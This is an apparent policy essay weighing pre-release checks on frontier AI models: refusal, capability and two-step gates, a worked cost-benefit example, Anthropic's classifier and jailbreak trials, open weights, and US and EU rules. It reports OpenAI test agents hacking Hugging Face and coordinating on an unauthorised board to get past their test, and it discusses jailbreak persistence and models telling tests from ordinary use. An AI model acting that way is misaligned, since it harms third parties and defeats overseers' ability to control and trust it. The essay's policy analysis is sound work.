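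OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own models. Its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", applies to a model that can either produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. It later gave Astra the rating, and AISI said its own results supported the rating for both models. Zero Energy is mainly evidence of the second ability, and the unsolved Elite challenges raise some doubt about the first.

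The condition still has two limits. First, no test has shown that these models can cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down a country's power supply while defenders fight back. Second, a dangerous model causes harm through jailbreaks only if people can jailbreak it. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an almost fivefold drop in the failure rate.

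This is a real improvement, but capability grew faster. On a network like Zero Energy, a jailbroken Astra would usually have got in, while a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol would apparently have failed, so Sol's weak refusals made no difference there. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. In practice, OpenAI's monitoring might catch someone who kept trying, and the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The depth of a jailbreak also matters a great deal, because one that produces a single forbidden answer may not sustain 15 hours of uninterrupted hacking.

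The two events of 2026 therefore support different sides. Anthropic appears to have been right that the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new. The government was right that Fable's safeguards were holding back dangerous abilities, as Anthropic had implied by restricting Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Anyone dismissing a jailbreak of such a model can no longer assume that the model has no dangerous abilities, and has to show that the jailbreak does not unlock them.

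So far, criminals don't seem to have needed them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC had seen by late November were faster and cheaper but exploited only familiar weaknesses. A week later, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organisations of every kind that progress in AI had changed the risks they face.

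How long safeguards on closed models matter depends on how closely open-weight models keep up with the leading ones. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber capability. The gap had since narrowed, though AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not reproduce the most recent jumps. If they do keep pace, models with Astra's abilities and refusals that users can remove will be available to download in 2027. Jailbreaking Astra would then once again add little, because attackers could get the same help from an open-weight model.

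## What a check before release should test

Critics object that getting past a model's refusals matters only if the model has a hazardous capability. A regulator who fully accepts this objection could still require a check before release, but would have to choose carefully what the check measures.

### Three kinds of gate

A *refusal gate* measures how reliably a model declines harmful requests and how hard it is to jailbreak. A *capability gate* measures what the model can do with its refusals removed, and blocks the release of any model that could contribute to severe harm. A *two-step gate* starts with the same capability test, but if the test finds a hazardous capability or can't rule one out, the developer can still release the model by showing that its safeguards are strong.

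Assuming that the tests are accurate, the gates treat four imaginary models as follows.

| Model | Refusal gate | Capability gate | Two-step gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, weak safeguards | Stop | Release | Release |
| Harmless, strong safeguards | Release | Release | Release |
| Hazardous, weak safeguards | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Hazardous, strong safeguards | Release | Stop | Release |

The objection is a good argument against the refusal gate, which would block the release of a harmless chatbot because someone had tricked it. A strict version would have blocked nearly every release in 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It would also encourage developers to make harmless models refuse more requests, which would make those models less useful to honest users.

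A capability gate avoids that mistake but does not take safeguards into account. It would have blocked the public release of Claude Fable 5 because it is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.

The two-step gate fits the objection best because it tests for jailbreaks only when the model could do something dangerous if it didn't refuse. It is close to a 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, which tied the terms of release to both a model's capabilities and its developer's control over them. The gate's weak point is a hazardous model with strong safeguards. Such a model is safe only while the safeguards hold, so someone has to keep testing them after release.

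### Why the objection calls for testing

The main reply is that the objection relies on knowing that a model is harmless, which for a new model requires testing.

Critics have some good arguments against testing every model before release. Older models often already supply the evidence. If a new model is smaller and weaker than several that have circulated for years without trouble, testing it would waste time, so a sensible check would exempt it. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can also test it after release and withdraw it if necessary, although that won't undo any harm done in the meantime.

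The best evidence about biological uplift comes from laboratory trials, and the largest one took eight weeks, during which developers launched four new frontier models. A check before release can't take that long for every model, so it has to rely on quicker tests, such as benchmarks and questioning by experts. These are weaker evidence of what a person could do with a model's help, and they may pass a hazardous model or flag a harmless one.

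The objection therefore supports testing, but whether it is worth requiring models to pass tests before release depends on how likely the hazard is, how good the tests are and how much is lost through the delay.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A new model has a 5% chance of being hazardous. Releasing a hazardous model with weak safeguards has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. The test takes 30 days, and each day of delay costs $1 million in lost benefits to users. The test detects 60% of hazardous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. When it flags a model, the developer adds stronger safeguards, which cost $50 million and prevent 80% of the expected loss.

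*value of the gate = (chance of hazard × detection rate × share of loss prevented × loss) − cost of delay − (chance of an alarm × cost of the response)*

The first term is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 × $2 billion, or $48 million. The delay costs $30 million. The chance of an alarm, true or false, is 12.5%, so the response costs $6.25 million on average. The gate is worth about $11.8 million, but that figure is sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

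| Change to the example | Value of the gate |
|---|---|
| No change | $11.8 million |
| The chance of hazard is 1% | −$25.7 million |
| The test detects only 20% of hazardous models | −$19.3 million |
| The stronger safeguards prevent only 20% of the loss | −$24.3 million |
| The test takes 90 days | −$48.3 million |
| Testers raise the alarm whenever they can't rule out a hazard (90% detection, 50% false alarms) | $16.0 million |
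| An alarm stops the release, which prevents the whole loss but costs $500 million in benefits | −$32.5 million |

With the other numbers unchanged, the gate is worth having only if the chance of hazard is above about 3.7%. This favours a gate for only the few most capable models.

The last two rows help explain why a two-step gate is attractive. Raising the alarm whenever a hazard remains possible produces many false alarms, which are tolerable if the only consequence is stronger safeguards. If every alarm stopped a release, the same rule would lose about $200 million. A regulator with a pure capability gate would therefore need much better evidence before acting.

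Passing the test is only limited evidence that a model is safe. In the original example, a model that passes still has a 2.3% chance of being hazardous, a little less than half the chance before the test. If people relaxed their other precautions after a pass, the check could leave them worse off. A pass is even weaker evidence when models can distinguish a test from ordinary use, because the test then detects fewer of the hazardous ones.

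A gate also prevents almost no loss if attackers can already get the same help from another model. And it fails if the assessor can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one proposed federal gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", meaning the staff and tools of the US government's AI testing centre. An overworked assessor could hold models back for months or approve them without a proper check, and in the example, both cause a loss.

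According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, drafts of the order that President Trump signed in June 2026 reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model before its wider release. The final version gave it up to 30 days, a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. A longer test should find more, but in the example even 95% detection would not justify a 90-day wait. Assessors could avoid much of the delay by starting before the model is finished.

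The probability of the disaster matters most to this estimate, and nobody knows it. If the disaster were ten times as likely, the gate would be worth $444 million. Calculations like this can't settle whether to have a gate, but they do show that there are separate reasons to oppose one. A person might think the hazard is improbable or that the tests are poor, and different evidence should change their mind in each case.

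### Anthropic's two-step gate

In May 2025 Anthropic applied a two-step gate to itself. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections its policy requires for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also requires these protections when Anthropic can't rule out that a model has this capability.

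The report does not say that any model had crossed the threshold, although people sometimes cite these protections as proof that a model had become dangerous. It calls the possibility of AI helping individuals to get such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established", and says that nobody can yet quantify the risk with confidence. Anthropic acted much like the cautious tester in the worked example.

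Anthropic's main addition was a set of classifiers that block dangerous material during a conversation. It also reviews conversations afterwards, pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and exempts vetted customers who have a legitimate need.

To test an earlier version of the classifiers, Anthropic had invited the public to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. This result is useful for a two-step gate because it measures how hard it is to get a lot of dangerous help rather than whether anyone can get a single forbidden answer. But the classifiers Anthropic put into service were smaller and had to let more harmless questions through, so they may have been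 easier to beat.

#### How much help survives a jailbreak?

Anthropic also ran a small trial of a jailbreak that an expert had recently developed. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied the jailbreak for them.

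| Group of eight | Result |
|---|---|
| Internet only | The baseline |
| Model without safeguards | Significantly better than both other groups |
| Model with safeguards, plus the jailbreak | No significant difference from the internet-only group |

Like OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o, this one tested a model with and without its safeguards. Supplying a working jailbreak also let Anthropic measure how much of the hazard the safeguards failed to block.

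The finding that the jailbroken model gave no significant help is weak by itself, because a trial with eight people in each group can reliably detect only a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. A moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison with the unprotected model is more convincing. People using that model did significantly better than people with the jailbroken one, even though Anthropic had given the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. Getting past the safeguards had apparently made the model much less useful.

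Anthropic calls the results preliminary and warns against assuming the same of all jailbreaks. The later tests of 28 jailbreaks give good reason to take that warning seriously, because Anthropic's most capable model lost far less of its ability than a small one did. A regulator would want to repeat the trial for each new model, using the best jailbreak known at the time.

The trial is also evidence about hazard, because a difference large enough to show up among so few people suggests that the unprotected model helped novices a great deal with planning. The Active Site trial that summer suggests that such help does not necessarily carry over to laboratory work.

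#### How strong is strong enough?

Anthropic's policy requires safeguards robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse. The company interprets this as significantly obstructing the most likely routes to harm, not stopping every attempt. It expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days.

Whether that is good enough depends on how attackers work. Anthropic assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, and a jailbreak that works only one day in ten would seriously hinder such a person. But someone who had saved up their questions could ask them all on a day when it worked. If the jailbreak had an independent 10% chance of working each day, trying daily for two months would almost certainly turn up such a day. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a detailed plan in one short burst and then carry it out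 without further help, and that its protection is weaker against such threats.

Fast repairs shorten the time during which a jailbreak works. In one test, training a classifier on variations of earlier attacks reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The training took less than an hour, although deploying the new classifier could take days. The share of advanced but harmless science questions that the classifier wrongly blocked also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5% of a test set. Repairs can therefore hinder biologists doing legitimate work, which is another reason to ask for such safeguards only when a model may be hazardous.

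Anthropic wrote and interpreted this standard, then judged that it had met it. The report is unusually open about its assumptions, but a developer with a product to launch has an interest in finding that it met the standard. A government or an independent assessor could use the same design and reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

### Open weights

A two-step gate adds little when a developer publishes a model's weights. Nearly every protection in Anthropic's plan depends on the model staying on computers that someone responsible controls. An open-weight release therefore has no dependable safeguards for the second step to test, so the gate can test only the model's capabilities.

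Publishing weights is also irreversible. Suppose a developer discovers after three months that a closed model is hazardous, and withdraws it. If the developer had published the weights, attackers might use the model for five years, 20 times as long. At the same rate of damage, the $2 billion loss in the worked example becomes $40 billion. A gate that stopped the release after every alarm would then be worth having even if the chance of hazard were only 0.5%, although each stopped release would lose $500 million in benefits.

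Publishing a model's weights can still be the better choice, especially if an equally capable open model is already in circulation. Researchers can study an open model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow, and small companies can adapt it. When it's unclear how dangerous a model is, a reasonable compromise is to offer it through a monitored service first and publish the weights later if nothing bad has happened. The 2023 proposal included something similar.

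That compromise relies on monitoring, which *AI safety is not a model property* describes as a notable advantage of closed models. An investigator reviewing an account can look at hundreds of requests together, whereas a model has to decide whether to refuse each request as it comes. Narayanan and Kapoor added in 2024 that developers had published too little for anyone to say how well monitoring worked. The later reports of banned accounts provide only some of the missing information.

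### Harm before release

A check at release cannot prevent harm that a model causes before then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past the test.

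The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had no malicious user, and nobody had jailbroken them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was going on. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so a check before release would not have covered it.

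The incident shows weaknesses in both sides of the 2023 argument. Critics were right that jailbreaks are a poor guide to danger, but the danger here was real and involved no jailbreak. Supporters rightly worried about capability but focused mostly on the moment of release. The harm also happened during the test itself, so a law that required more capability tests without saying how to contain them could cause more incidents like this.

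Outsiders learned less from the investigation than they might have. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR over a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Fortune notes that OpenAI had asked for a review of only the week from 7 to 13 July. An accident investigator would normally expect a much broader inquiry.

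One response is to move the check earlier. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the US Senate for more examination of models both before companies deploy them internally and before they release them. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a development licence partly for this reason. But a model in development changes all the time, and a laboratory can't wait 30 days for permission each time. Standing rules are probably more practical at this stage. They could require developers to isolate agents from the internet, monitor them and report incidents promptly, and an inspector could check that the isolation works.

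### Defending the targets instead

Some critics of model-level safety would put the effort elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model. Their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

This policy has a big advantage over any check before release, because nobody has to predict which model will be hazardous and the protection works against every attacker. A hospital with well-protected computers is safer even from people who use foreign models, open-weight models or no AI at all. Some measures would be worthwhile even if AI posed no danger. A reader of the 2024 essay gave the example of better ventilation in buildings, which reduces the spread of ordinary viruses as well as engineered ones.

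But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society". For instance, now that anyone can generate a realistic video, everyone has to learn new ways to decide what to believe. AI developers profit from their models while schools, small businesses and local governments pay to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this cost, but saw no legal way to make them.

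Resilience also develops slowly and unevenly. A bank can update its software in days, while a rural water company may take years, and an attacker can choose the slower one. In biology, building up vaccines and disease surveillance takes even longer.

In the worked example, if better defences halved the expected loss to $1 billion, the gate would lose about $12 million instead of gaining that much. People who expect society to adapt quickly can therefore reasonably oppose a gate, but those who expect adaptation to take years should see it as a way to buy time, especially if defenders get the model first. The Project Glasswing partners who used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws had such a head start.

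### What current rules test

Most existing rules for frontier models work differently from all three gates. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are their own plans for managing severe risks. An official enforcing such a rule checks that a company has a plan, and perhaps that the company follows it. The plan determines whether the model is tested.

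The European Union goes further. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Act is closer to inspection than licensing. This works tolerably for closed models but poorly for open weights, which the Commission can't recall.

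President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up something close to the first half of a two-step gate. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

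This tests capability, as the objection calls for, and gives defenders an early start. The order also promotes resilience, for example by helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. But section 3 covers only cyber capability, so it leaves out the biological risks that prompted much of the original debate. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Ten days later, though, the government used export controls to take Fable 5 offline over a reported jailbreak, so developers could not safely assume they were free to release any model they chose.

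Six companies have since made voluntary promises to the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The promises set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

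*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that Congress is considering. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests | What it requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal or external deployment, against government standards |
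| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to the licence that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That fits the commerce secretary's statement that the government had worked to "approve" Fable 5, but seems at odds with an executive order that disclaims any licensing power. If the power were written into law, developers would at least know beforehand what they had to show.

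The SAFE AI Act would deal better with incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because its tests would also apply before internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about who pays. It would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

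Who runs the test may matter as much as what it tests. Unless the law prevents it, a company that pays its own assessor can shop around for a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But the government would need assessors skilled enough to find what the developers missed, and the developers can pay people with those skills far more.

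Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, its regular tests would begin in the middle of 2028. Until then, officials could halt a dangerous model but would have no routine tests to identify one.
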